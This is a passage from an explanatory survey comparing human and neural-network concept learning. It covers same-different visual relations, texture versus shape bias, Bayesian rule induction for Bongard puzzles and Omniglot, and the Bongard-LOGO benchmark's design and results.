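ResNet-50 could learn to sort these pictures, but it needed far more examples than people did. With 100 training pictures, it averaged 90% on the spatial-relation problems and 63% on the same-different ones. Stabinger and colleagues also doubt that it learned sameness. The SVRT program draws different shapes independently, so they rarely look alike, and a few rough features are usually enough to tell them apart. When ResNet-50 wrongly called two shapes identical, they tended to share such features. For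 example, both might have three sharp corners.

Funke's group had not tested the network on pictures from outside the SVRT, according to Nautilus' *Same or Different?* In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks on problem 1 and then tested them on pairs of objects drawn in other styles. The networks still correctly classified pairs of regular or irregular closed shapes, which resemble the training pictures, but tended to misclassify pairs of lines or arrows. For a person who has understood "the same", it shouldn't matter whether the objects are blobs or arrows. Puebla told Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that these networks had not generalized, but warned against concluding that no convolutional network could.

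Her caution proved sensible. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained each network on one of four kinds of object and tested it on all four: outlined blobs like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. The best network, trained only on blobs, scored 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs. It also reached 80% to 90% on realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table. These objects were turned at random and no two matched pixel for pixel, so the network can't have relied only on finding identical patches.

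This network differed from the earlier ones in both its design and its previous training. It was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer on. It had also been trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match 400 million pictures with their captions. The networks in the earlier dispute had trained either on the puzzles alone or on ImageNet and then the puzzles. Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed that ResNet-50 stays at chance on new blobs if it starts from random weights.

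CLIP training seems to have helped more consistently than the transformer design did. A ResNet-50 with CLIP training that learned from blobs scored between 82% and 87% on the other three kinds of object. When the ResNet-50 and the transformer learned from handwritten characters, the ResNet-50 averaged 89% on the other kinds. The transformer averaged less, 82%, mainly because it scored 55% on blobs. Tartaglini and colleagues can't tell whether CLIP helps because of the number of pictures, their variety, or captions that contain words like "same" and "two of".

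The choice of training objects mattered just as much. After training on photographs, the same transformer scored 100% on new photographs and 50% on blobs. Luck also affected the results, since one in five runs of the best combination generalized much less well than the rest. Each network trained on 6,400 labelled pairs, while infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples, according to research that Tartaglini and colleagues cite.

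The two studies are compatible. Puebla and Bowers showed that a high score on familiar pictures doesn't prove that a network has learned sameness, and Tartaglini and colleagues found a network that passed a much harder test. Tartaglini's team didn't use Puebla and Bowers's lines and arrows, so the scores are not directly comparable. Other researchers have tried networks designed to separate a picture into objects before relating them. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that this helped with unfamiliar pictures, but only partly.

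*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can learn this relation when trained with meta-learning. The failures of 2018 were therefore due at least partly to how researchers trained the networks.

### Texture and overall shape

Another explanation for the gap is that networks rely on texture and other local detail, while people rely on overall shape. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how Robert Geirhos, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, arrived at it. He wanted to know why adding a little noise to a picture caused image classifiers to make so many mistakes. Noise leaves an object's outline mostly intact but quickly distorts its surface texture. His group then tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture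 of another. People mostly identified the object by its shape, while the networks mostly went by texture.

A network that uses an object's outline may still not use its overall shape, because it could recognize a bear from a few pieces of outline regardless of how they fit together. James Elder and a colleague at York University in Toronto tested this by cutting objects up and reassembling them wrongly. The changes confused people but not convolutional networks, according to York University's *Study* (2022), a press release about the work. The networks evidently made little use of how the parts were arranged.

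In a more recent comparison, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 neural networks of many designs and training methods. The Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz describes the experiment in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognizable outline. In a third version, many small copies of an object filled the picture. This preserved the object's details but not its usual outline.

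None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions. When the silhouette was the only clue, the networks consistently did worse than people. Their mistakes could also be odd. Spektrum, a German science magazine, mentions altered pictures that networks classified as crossword puzzles. Given the size of the study, the result is unlikely to depend on one unlucky choice of network. However, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading and the contours inside an object also convey its shape. Silhouettes remove these along with texture, so they test only part of what "shape" means.

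People don't always recognize objects better than networks. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, people saw each picture for 50 or 200 milliseconds. Networks matched or beat them on drills, plungers and safety pins, while people did much better on baskets, plates and vases. A single forward pass can also be enough to perceive outlines. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes simple networks without feedback that learned to join short line fragments into a contour. Scientists had often attributed this ability to feedback in the brain.

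Object recognition provides only indirect evidence about rule learning. Naming a cat from its silhouette requires a network to match an unusual picture to a category it has already learned, while solving a Bongard problem requires it to find which property matters, which may be one it was never trained to output. A network could fail to recognize silhouettes but still detect that six figures have three sides each, or recognize every silhouette but fail to identify what six of them have in common.

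Texture can't explain the failures on the SVRT, because its plain outlines have almost no texture. But texture does affect which rule a network learns when several would work. Tartaglini and colleagues trained their transformer on pairs of objects that matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three. They then showed it pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes, and it called 89% of them the same. After training on plain grey versions of the objects, it called only 2% the same. The network could learn to compare shapes, but didn't when colour and texture were enough to get the right answer.

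## 2015 to 2024: explaining human learning as a search over possible rules

The transformer that ignored shape when colour and texture were enough had found one of several rules that fitted its training pictures. People face the same problem with Bongard's puzzles. An irrelevant yes/no feature that holds for half of all pictures has a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting the twelve drawings by accident, or 1 in 2,048 if either side can be the one that has it. Combining features produces more false rules. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and whether the two features in a pair agree is itself a yes/no feature, so these pairs alone add two or three false rules on average.

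Measurements with an adjustable cut-off fit by accident even more often. If total line length is unrelated to the rule and every ordering of the twelve drawings is equally likely, the six left-hand drawings will have the six highest or six lowest values in 2 of 924 cases, or 1 in 462. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, give an example using a decision tree, a standard program that sorts items by a series of tests on their measurements. For puzzle 2, large against small figures, the tree used the perimeter, which works. For puzzle 71, figures nested three deep against two deep, it sorted all twelve drawings correctly by combining small accidental differences that had nothing to do with nesting.

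### Bayes' rule and the size principle

A learner therefore needs some preference among the rules that fit. Cognitive scientists often model this preference with Bayes' rule:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h).

Here h is a possible rule and X is the set of examples. The prior, P(h), is how plausible the rule was before the learner saw any examples. The likelihood, P(X | h), is the probability of getting these examples if the rule is correct. Multiplying the two for each rule, then rescaling the results so they add up to one, gives the posterior, P(h | X), which is how plausible each rule is after the learner has seen the examples.

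The likelihood depends on where the examples came from. Suppose that someone draws n positive examples at random from all the pictures that obey the rule, and write |h| for the number of such pictures. Then

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n

if every example obeys the rule, and zero otherwise. A narrow rule gains on a broad one with each further example that fits both. This is the size principle.

For instance, suppose there are 40 possible convex polygons, 10 of which are triangles. The likelihood of six particular triangles is (1/10)^6 under the rule "triangle" and (1/40)^6 under "convex polygon". The six examples therefore favour "triangle" by 4^6 to 1, or 4,096 to 1, while a single triangle would favour it by only 4 to 1. Someone drawing at random from all the convex polygons could easily get one triangle, but would rarely get six in a row.

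The same calculation can be done in bits. As *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) points out, taking the negative logarithm turns a Bayesian formula into a description length. The best rule is then the one with the smallest value of

−log₂ P(h) + n log₂ |h|.

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and the second is the number needed to pick out the n examples from the pictures that obey it. Each triangle takes 3.3 bits under "triangle" and 5.3 under "convex polygon". Six triangles therefore take 12 fewer bits under "triangle", which makes them 2^12, or 4,096, times as probable under that rule. The two rules would have the same total if "triangle" took 12 more bits to state than "convex polygon".

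The length of a rule matters because the size principle by itself favours rules that are too narrow. A rule that lists the six triangles in the puzzle covers six shapes instead of ten, so the size principle favours it over "triangle" by (10/6)^6, or about 21 to 1, even though it fails on every new triangle. A prior that favours short rules can prevent this, since a list of six particular shapes takes much longer to state than "triangle".

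The advantage of 4,096 to 1 disappears if the examples aren't drawn from the concept. Suppose a teacher has a box that happens to contain only triangles, takes out six and labels each according to the rule. All six labels are certain to be positive under either rule. The likelihoods are therefore equal, however many triangles the teacher takes out, and only the prior can favour one rule over the other.

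A single square labelled negative would decide between the two rules, because a square is a convex polygon and the label would reduce the likelihood of that rule to zero. A star labelled negative wouldn't distinguish them, since neither rule covers it. In a set of 100 shapes where 30 of the 90 non-triangles are convex polygons, a random negative example rules out "convex polygon" a third of the time. Six random negative examples would all fail to rule it out about 9% of the time, whereas someone who knows which mistake a learner is likely to make can rule it out with one chosen example.

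Bongard often chose positive and negative examples that nearly matched. *Towards a Solution to Bongard Problems* (Youssef, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) describes a puzzle in which most of the positive examples have a near twin among the negative ones, so the few remaining differences stand out. Suppose a learner is considering 1,000 unrelated yes/no features, one of which is the rule. A random positive example and a random negative one will differ in about 500 of them, and any of these could be the rule. If a matched pair differs in only three features, the rule must be one of those three.

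### Learning a character from one example

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) applied Bayesian learning to handwriting. Their dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, each drawn by 20 people. It includes the pen strokes as well as the finished images.

Their method, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies how many strokes the character has and which basic pen movements make up each stroke. It also specifies where each stroke begins, for example at the end of an earlier one. Running the program with some random variation in the movements produces a new drawing of the same character. Write ψ for the program, θ for the pen movements of one particular drawing and I for the resulting image. Their joint probability is

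P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

The model learned the prior, P(ψ), from 964 characters in 30 alphabets. This prior included common movements and the usual ways of joining strokes. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the model searched for programs that could have produced the image. It then adjusted those programs to fit a second image and calculated how probable the second image would be if it showed the same character.

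In the main test, the learner saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing would give an error rate of 95%. Forty people recruited online had an error rate of 4.5%, and the model had 3.3%. A simple convolutional network had an error rate of 13.5%, and a network designed to compare pairs of images had 8.0%. In a later review, *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) call the human figure an upper bound on people's errors, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well.

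The model's errors rose to 14.0% when the researchers allowed only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they disrupted part of what it had learned from other characters. Both the use of multiple strokes and the learning from other characters therefore contributed to its accuracy.

Networks seemed to catch up quickly, but often on an easier test. Many researchers tested them on distinguishing characters from different alphabets, which look less alike than characters from the same alphabet, and trained them on more characters. They also rotated the training characters and counted the rotated versions as new ones. A prototypical network, which compares feature vectors, had an error rate of 4.0% under these conditions, but 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test.

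They also argue that 30 alphabets is far more than most people know, and that a fairer comparison would use five. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, tested a newer network, AttentiveMatcher, trained on either 30 alphabets or five. It uses attention to compare parts of one image with parts of another. The table gives error rates on the original test.

| Model | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters | 5 alphabets plus rotated characters |
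|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Prototypical network (retrained for the 2019 review) | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | not reported |
| AttentiveMatcher (2021) | 2.5% | 21.0% | 1.8% | 4.9% |

By 2021, a network made fewer errors than people when trained on 30 alphabets, and about as many when trained on five if the training included rotated characters. Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score with 30 alphabets, but for that score the network matched all 20 new images at once and could use the fact that each showed a different character, whereas people matched one image at a time. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) introduced a harder collection of characters because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot.

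The accuracy of Bayesian program learning may come more from using strokes than from the Bayesian search. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* describes a much simpler method that splits characters into strokes, fits a smooth curve to each and chooses the character whose curves are closest. Its error rate was 7.75%. Stroke data alone is not enough, however, since AttentiveMatcher's error rate rose from 2.5% to 14.5% when Polis and Ilin gave it stroke coordinates instead of images, and reached 55% with only five alphabets.

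Sorting was one of five tasks that Lake and colleagues set. In another, people and the model each drew new examples of a character after seeing it once. Judges identified the model's drawings correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 2019 review by Lake and colleagues found that no new method had attempted all five tasks, and that networks often drew examples that varied too much or too little. People can do more with a new character than recognize it, so a model that matches their error rate at sorting may not have learned the character as they do.

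Omniglot is also easier than Bongard's puzzles in that the learner knows in advance that each image shows a character made with a pen, and that the task is to match it. In a Bongard problem, the relevant property could be size, number, position or something the learner has never thought of.

### A language for Bongard's puzzles

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes both Lake and colleagues' method and Depeweg and colleagues' method for Bongard problems as "probabilistic program induction". Such methods treat a concept as a program and assign probabilities to the possible programs. Depeweg and colleagues described their method in a 2018 preprint and published it in a journal in 2024.

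Their system first uses standard image processing to find the separate figures in each drawing. It identifies circles, triangles and rectangles, and measures properties such as position, area and elongation. It measures convexity by dividing a figure's area by the area of its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around the figure. The ratio is 1 for a convex figure and lower for one with a dent.

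A formal language combines these properties into rules. The solution to puzzle 3, outlined against filled, is

LEFT: ∃(OUTLINE(FIGURES)).

FIGURES is the set of all figures in a drawing, OUTLINE keeps only the outlined ones, and ∃ means that at least one is left. The rule must be true of every drawing on the left and false of every drawing on the right. A longer rule solves puzzle 27:

RIGHT: >(OUTLINE(FIGURES), SOLID(FIGURES)).

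In words, the drawings on the right contain more outlined figures than filled ones. An expression can also use the same operation more than once. INSIDE(FIGURES) gives the figures that lie inside another figure, so ∃(INSIDE(INSIDE(FIGURES))) expresses the three levels of nesting in puzzle 71.

Each step in building a rule is a choice from a list of options, and the prior depends on these choices. If a list has K options and a rule uses them c₁, c₂, …, c_K times, making n choices in all, that list contributes a factor of

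(K − 1)! × c₁! × c₂! × … × c_K! / (n + K − 1)!

to the prior. The full prior multiplies the factors from all six lists in the grammar. With ten options, one choice gives 1/10. Two different choices give 1/110, while making the same choice twice gives 2/110. The prior thus favours short rules and, among rules of the same length, those that reuse the same parts.

The likelihood is simpler than the size principle. It is 1 if the rule separates all twelve drawings and everything the rule mentions appears in at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. The second condition reflects Depeweg and colleagues' view that Bongard problems are acts of communication. Bongard chose his drawings to help people find the rule, so someone illustrating "circles or triangles" would include at least one of each. The system therefore rejects any rule that mentions triangles if the puzzle contains none, and any rule about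 one figure being inside another if no drawing shows this.

The system starts its search with one rule and repeatedly replaces part of it with a random alternative. It tends to keep changes that raise the rule's probability, but sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it move past rules that no single change would improve. It records 300,000 rules for each puzzle, discards those that misclassify any drawing, and estimates the probability of each remaining rule from how often it appears. Depeweg and colleagues could not get the system to work until they used the condition about helpful examples to narrow the search.

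They tried the system on 39 of Bongard's hundred puzzles and judged that it solved 35, counting a solution only if all three authors agreed it was reasonable. In the other four, the intended rule was among the top five but ranked below a shorter rule. For puzzle 48, the shorter rule exploited a cut-off in the image processing.

They marked the system's answers fairly leniently. Puzzle 47 contrasts a triangle inside a circle with a circle inside a triangle. The system found that the left-hand drawings have a triangle inside something and a circle containing something. Its language couldn't express that the triangle was inside the circle, but they still counted the puzzle as solved. Wüst and colleagues might not have, since they gave no credit for "circle" against "non-circle".

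Thirty of the 39 puzzles are among problems 2 to 50, and the system solved 27 of those 30. That is more than the average of 20 for Wüst and colleagues' online participants but far fewer than the 42 for Depeweg's students. However, the system's designers marked its answers themselves and had redrawn the puzzles as clean, high-resolution images.

### Was the language made to fit the puzzles?

The system could attempt only 39 puzzles, largely because its language couldn't express reasonable solutions to many of the others. Depeweg and colleagues also left out puzzles that involve overlapping figures or knowledge of the world, such as the letters in puzzle 100. Youssef and colleagues object that the system is limited to puzzles that suit its hand-made features. Depeweg and colleagues also chose the vocabulary by looking for themes that recur in Bongard's puzzles. The score of 35 out of 39 therefore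 shows that the system can usually find a good rule when people have already supplied the right vocabulary, but not that the vocabulary would work on new puzzles. Trying the unchanged system on Hofstadter's 56 puzzles would have tested that better.

Depeweg and colleagues reply that adults already have concepts such as "outlined" and "inside" when they first see a Bongard problem. The system is meant to explain how people combine familiar concepts into new ones, not how they acquired the familiar ones. They also say they tried not to add anything that would help with only one puzzle, and that a neural network could in principle replace their image processing. Some of the vocabulary is only shorthand. For instance, LARGE(TRIANGLES) means the same as HIGH(TRIANGLES, SIZE), and a learner that often used the longer phrase could store it as a single unit.

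This defence works well for "triangle" and "inside", but less well for convexity. In puzzle 4, 96% of the system's samples for the left side were a single rule, that the figures there are more convex. Only 5 of Foundalis's 31 students solved this puzzle. People may notice dents in a figure, but they evidently don't have a ready-made measure of convexity as the system does. The system also solved puzzle 28, which none of the students did, so it isn't simply a model of an adult's knowledge.

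Another problem, which Linhares had warned of, is that the system divides drawings into figures in a fixed way. Puzzle 66 contrasts a horizontal row of separate circles with a vertical one, and some drawings also contain circles that touch. The system treats touching circles as a single figure, so it can't recognize them as circles. It still found a rule that sorts the drawings, but Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge that it did so "for the wrong reasons". The system compares all twelve drawings before setting the cut-off for what counts as large, but it has no similar way to reconsider what counts as an object.

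In *Perception and simulation during concept learning*, Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023) write that Bongard problems often require people to create new descriptions. A learner with a fixed vocabulary can combine its terms in new ways, but some puzzles, such as those about necks, seem to need a new basic term.

In *Using Program Synthesis and Inductive Logic Programming to solve Bongard Problems* (2021), Sonwane, Chitlangia and colleagues tried to have the machine build some of its own vocabulary. They used DreamCoder, an existing system, which started with simple drawing commands such as "move forward" and "pen up". It searched for a program to draw each picture and saved useful sequences as new commands, including ones for drawing a circle and a triangle. A second program then looked for a logical rule that distinguished the two sets of drawing programs.

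This method solved 8 of 14 puzzles that Sonwane and colleagues had drawn to match Bongard's. For "triangle above square", it used the newly invented commands for the two shapes and compared their heights. Three of the six failures involved things that the drawing commands couldn't represent, such as filled shapes. In the other three, the search didn't find programs to draw the pictures, in one case because there were too many lines.

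The result answers part of the objection, since nobody gave the system a concept of "triangle". But people still chose the drawing commands and supplied many of the comparisons for the final rules. The solution to the puzzle about a triangle and an arc depends on one of these comparisons, which checks whether an angle lies between 90 and 270 degrees. An invented vocabulary can also lead to strange rules. For a puzzle about small shapes, part of the solution was that a polygon's side length was less than its number of sides. That happened to be true of the small polygons in these drawings, but it isn't what "small" means. Langenfeld and colleagues later had language models write the programs, which removes the need for a fixed grammar.

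### Do prior knowledge and helpful examples explain the gap?

These models suggest that people need so few examples because they already know a lot about which properties are likely to matter, and because they can assume that the puzzle's designer chose the examples to be helpful. A network that starts from random weights and trains on the pictures from a single puzzle has neither advantage.

The case for prior knowledge is strong, at least for Omniglot. Lake and colleagues stress in their 2019 review that people never learn from scratch. Their model, which has built-in knowledge of strokes, did almost as well with five alphabets as with 30, while the networks did much worse with five. If this explanation is right, networks should improve when they get more relevant experience. The results for AttentiveMatcher fit that prediction, as does the success of CLIP-trained networks at judging sameness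 in unfamiliar pictures.

Foundalis's results also roughly fit the idea that people search through rules in an order set by their prior knowledge. A shared prior would explain why his students seldom settled on one of the many accidental rules, and running out of time or ideas during the search would explain why most of their failures ended with no answer. But the fit is only approximate, and a system that solves puzzles by searching through rules is not evidence that people do the same.

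Helpful examples make some puzzles easier. In puzzle 21, every positive example contains a small figure, and in one of them all the figures are small. Depeweg and colleagues point out that without that drawing, a solver might think a large figure also had to be present. Their system's need for the condition about helpful examples is weaker evidence, because a learner can ignore triangles in a puzzle that has none without thinking about Bongard's intentions. If all six examples are circles, a learner who assumes they were drawn at random would also prefer "circle" to "circle or triangle". If the two shapes were equally common among examples of "circle or triangle", six random examples would all be circles only once in 64 times.

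People can also learn quickly from examples that nobody chose to help them. In Fleuret and colleagues' experiment, a program drew the pictures at random within each rule, and the students usually learned the rule from a handful of them. The students could still benefit from the size principle, because the positive examples came from the concept. But they had no matched pairs, so prior knowledge probably explains more of people's advantage over networks on that test.

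## 2020: Bongard-LOGO, a test large enough to train networks on

A network could learn some of the prior knowledge that people have by practising on many puzzles first. Bongard's hundred puzzles are too few for that, and their solutions are sentences, which most networks of the time couldn't write. The blog post *Building a Benchmark for Human-Level Concept Learning and Reasoning*, from NVIDIA, the chip company where some of the researchers worked, gives these two reasons for designing a new test.

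Bongard-LOGO, by Nie and colleagues, has 12,000 problems, each with seven positive and seven negative pictures. Six of each form the support set. The solver has to sort the other two into positive and negative, but doesn't have to state the rule.

### How a program draws the puzzles

LOGO is a programming language in which commands move a "turtle" that draws a line behind it. Nie and colleagues used two commands, one for a straight line and one for an arc. Each command also sets the style of the stroke, its length and the turn that follows. A stroke can be plain, zigzag, or a row of small circles, squares or triangles. This program, adapted from the code that Nie and colleagues released, draws a rectangle:

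line(normal, 0.9, 0.25)

line(triangle, 0.5, 0.25)

line(normal, 0.9, 0.25)

line(triangle, 0.5, 0.25)

The first number is the length and the second is the turn, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A turn of 0.5 means straight ahead, and 0.25 means 90 degrees to the right. The turtle draws a long plain side, turns right, draws a short side made of little triangles, and then repeats these steps. The starting point, starting direction and unit of length are random, so one program can produce rectangles of many sizes at many angles.

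In each of the 3,600 free-form problems, the rule is a random program of this kind, which generates all the positive examples. Each shape has two to nine strokes, and each picture contains one or two shapes. To make a negative example, the generator changes one command at random. For example, if the rule were the rectangle program, changing the third command to line(zigzag, 0.9, 0.25) would turn one of the rectangle's long sides into a zigzag. The generator uses only a few well-separated lengths and angles for these shapes, because otherwise a negative example could look just like a positive one.

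The 4,000 basic-shape problems use 627 shapes designed by people. The rule in each problem is a single shape or a pair, such as "funnel and hourglass" or "turtle and parallelogram". When the rule is a fan and a trapezoid, the negative examples show other pairs. Stroke style doesn't matter in these problems, so a rectangle with a zigzag side is still a rectangle.

The other 4,400 problems use the same shapes but have abstract rules. Each rule is either one of 25 attributes, such as convex, symmetric or "necked", or a combination of two. Nie and colleagues made 20 problems for each rule, which implies 220 rules.

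Bongard-LOGO is much larger than Bongard's collection, but its rules cover a narrower range. They never depend on a shape's size, position or angle, or on the distance between two shapes, so Bongard's puzzles about large and small figures, or figures on the left and on the right, have no counterpart. A reviewer of Nie and colleagues' paper also noted that the test has no filled shapes, which excludes Bongard's third puzzle.

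### What the test sets hold out

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 problems for training, 900 for choosing settings and 1,800 for testing. The test problems are split into four sets, each requiring a different kind of generalization.

| Test set | Problems | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form shapes | 600 | Programs one stroke longer than any in training |
| Basic shapes | 480 | Pairs of shapes that no training problem used as its rule |
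| New combinations | 400 | 20 new pairs of attributes, though each attribute appears in training |
| New attribute | 320 | "Eight straight lines", alone or combined with another attribute |

A reviewer called these choices fairly arbitrary and asked why the programs were only one stroke longer and why Nie and colleagues had held out that particular attribute. Nie and colleagues explain that one extra stroke is a basic case, and that they tried nothing harder because it was already difficult for the networks. They chose "eight straight lines" because the training problems include other numbers of lines, so a network could easily extend what it had learned. This makes the last test set a mild test of whether a network can discover a new attribute. High scores on it wouldn't show that a network could discover an attribute such as symmetry without being trained on it.

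### Prototypical networks

One of the methods that Nie and colleagues tried was the prototypical network, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed for learning new categories from a few examples. It labels each query by the nearer class average, as described earlier. Write f(x) for the feature vector that the network, called the encoder, produces for picture x. The average for class k is

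c(k) = (1/|S(k)|) × Σ f(x),

where S(k) is the set of examples of class k and the sum runs over all of them. This average is the prototype of the class. A Bongard-LOGO problem has two prototypes, each the average of six vectors.

During training, the method also needs a measure of how confident it is. Write d₊ and d₋ for the squared distances from the query's vector to the positive and negative prototypes. The probability that the query is positive is then

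P(positive) = exp(−d₊) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)).

Training adjusts the encoder's weights, one batch of problems at a time, to make the correct label more probable. The weights stay fixed during testing, so a new problem changes only the prototypes.

Snell and colleagues point out that this amounts to a linear classifier. The difference between the two squared distances is

d₋ − d₊ = 2 (c₊ − c₋) · f(q) + |c₋|² − |c₊|²,

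where q is the query image, and c₊ and c₋ are the two prototypes. This is a weighted sum of the query's features plus a constant, and the query counts as positive if the total is above zero. Bongard had criticized the same kind of flat boundary. The difference is that this boundary separates feature vectors instead of raw pixels, and each problem gets its own.

The method works well when categories stay the same from one problem to the next. Given five examples of each of five new categories of photographs, Snell and colleagues' network chose the right category 68.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In those problems a photograph of a dog always belongs with the other dogs, whereas in Bongard-LOGO the same picture can be a positive example in one problem and a negative example in another.

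### Why encoding one picture at a time is a handicap

Suppose the encoder gives each picture two numbers. The first is 1 for a rectangle and 0 for a triangle. The second is a learned value z if the shape has a zigzag side and 0 if it doesn't. A rectangle with plain sides gets the vector (1, 0) in every problem, because the encoder processes each picture without access to the others.

A free-form problem might have rectangles with one zigzag side as positive examples and the same rectangles with plain sides as negative examples. The positive prototype is then (1, z) and the negative prototype is (1, 0). A plain rectangle, which should be classified as negative, has a squared distance of z² from the positive prototype and 0 from the negative one, so a large z makes the correct answer more certain.

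A basic-shape problem might instead contrast rectangles with triangles. By chance, four of the six rectangles have a zigzag side, but only two of the six triangles do. The positive prototype is (1, 2z/3) and the negative one is (0, z/3). The plain rectangle should now count as positive. Its squared distance is 4z²/9 from the positive prototype and 1 + z²/9 from the negative one. The table gives the probability of the correct label in each problem.

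| Value of z | Free-form problem (correct label: negative) | Basic-shape problem (correct label: positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 12% |

Training on free-form problems therefore pushes z up, while training on basic-shape problems like this one pushes it down. Such uneven splits are common. If each picture has a 50% chance of containing a zigzag, the number of pictures with zigzags differs by two or more between the two sides in 39% of problems.

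The encoder could compensate by also making the first number larger, to move rectangles and triangles further apart, but this would cause trouble in an abstract problem where both might be positive because they are convex. Any fixed set of weights is a compromise between rules that depend on different features. A person can see that zigzags appear on both sides of the basic-shape problem and ignore them. Later networks that compare the examples with one another can do something similar.

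### Eight methods and their scores

All the methods used ResNet-15, a 15-layer convolutional network, to process the pictures. Besides prototypical networks, Nie and colleagues tried the following:

- SNAIL processes the labelled examples as a sequence and uses attention to pick out the information it needs for the query.
- MetaOptNet fits a new linear classifier to the feature vectors of each support set.
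- ANIL adjusts only the last layer of the network to each support set.
- Meta-Baseline also compares the query with the average of each class. One version learns from the problems alone, while the other first trains without labels using MoCo, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture.
- WReN-Bongard compares the pictures in pairs. It is based on a network for Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver has to complete a grid of figures.
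- CNN-Baseline stacks the query on top of the six positive examples, as if they were the colour channels of a single picture, does the same with the negative examples, and then classifies the result in the ordinary way.

The table shows the percentage of pictures each method sorted correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Nie and colleagues reported a single human score for the two abstract test sets combined.

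| Solver | Free-form | Basic shapes | New combinations | New attribute | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL | 56.3 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 59.2 |
| Prototypical network | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 73.3 |
| MetaOptNet | 60.3 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| ANIL | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
| Meta-Baseline, from scratch | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 75.4 |
| Meta-Baseline, after MoCo | 65.9 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 81.2 |
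| WReN-Bongard | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 78.7 |
| CNN-Baseline | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| "Expert" people | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 (pooled) | 90.7 (pooled) | – |
| "Amateur" people | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 (pooled) | 71.0 (pooled) | – |

The best network in the table scored about 26 percentage points below the experts on every test set. A version of Meta-Baseline that also learned from the drawing programs did somewhat better, but still much worse than the experts.

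The networks also did poorly on problems they had already seen. After 100 passes through the training set, the best one sorted only 81.2% of the training pictures correctly, so longer programs and new combinations were not their only difficulty. WReN-Bongard scored 78.7% on the training problems but close to 50% on new ones, so it had mostly learned things that applied only to the training set.

Two reviewers wondered whether networks designed for photographs could process pictures made of thin black lines. To check, Nie and colleagues trained ResNet-15 to recognize a single attribute from 28,000 labelled pictures. It scored 97.0% on new pictures when the attribute was "convex" and 97.1% when it was "has two parts". The network could therefore recognize at least these two attributes when the labels always referred to the same one, but working out from twelve pictures which of many attributes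 mattered was much harder.

One reviewer also brought up rotation. Bongard-LOGO rotates its shapes randomly, and an ordinary convolutional network treats a rotated shape as a new pattern. Other researchers had designed networks that handle rotation automatically, but Nie and colleagues didn't try them. Such a network might have scored higher without being any better at finding rules.

### Twelve people, in two groups

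The human scores come from the twelve people described earlier, who each tried 20 problems per test set after lengthy instructions. Nie and colleagues' first submission mentioned "3-5 human subjects", and a reviewer asked why it didn't give an exact number.

The "experts" had no special training but took longer over the instructions and the tasks. The "amateurs", according to Nie and colleagues, "quickly skim the instructions or do not follow them at all". The experts' scores therefore show what people can do when they make an effort and know what kinds of rule to expect. The amateurs' scores are harder to interpret, since some amateurs may not have been doing the task as intended.

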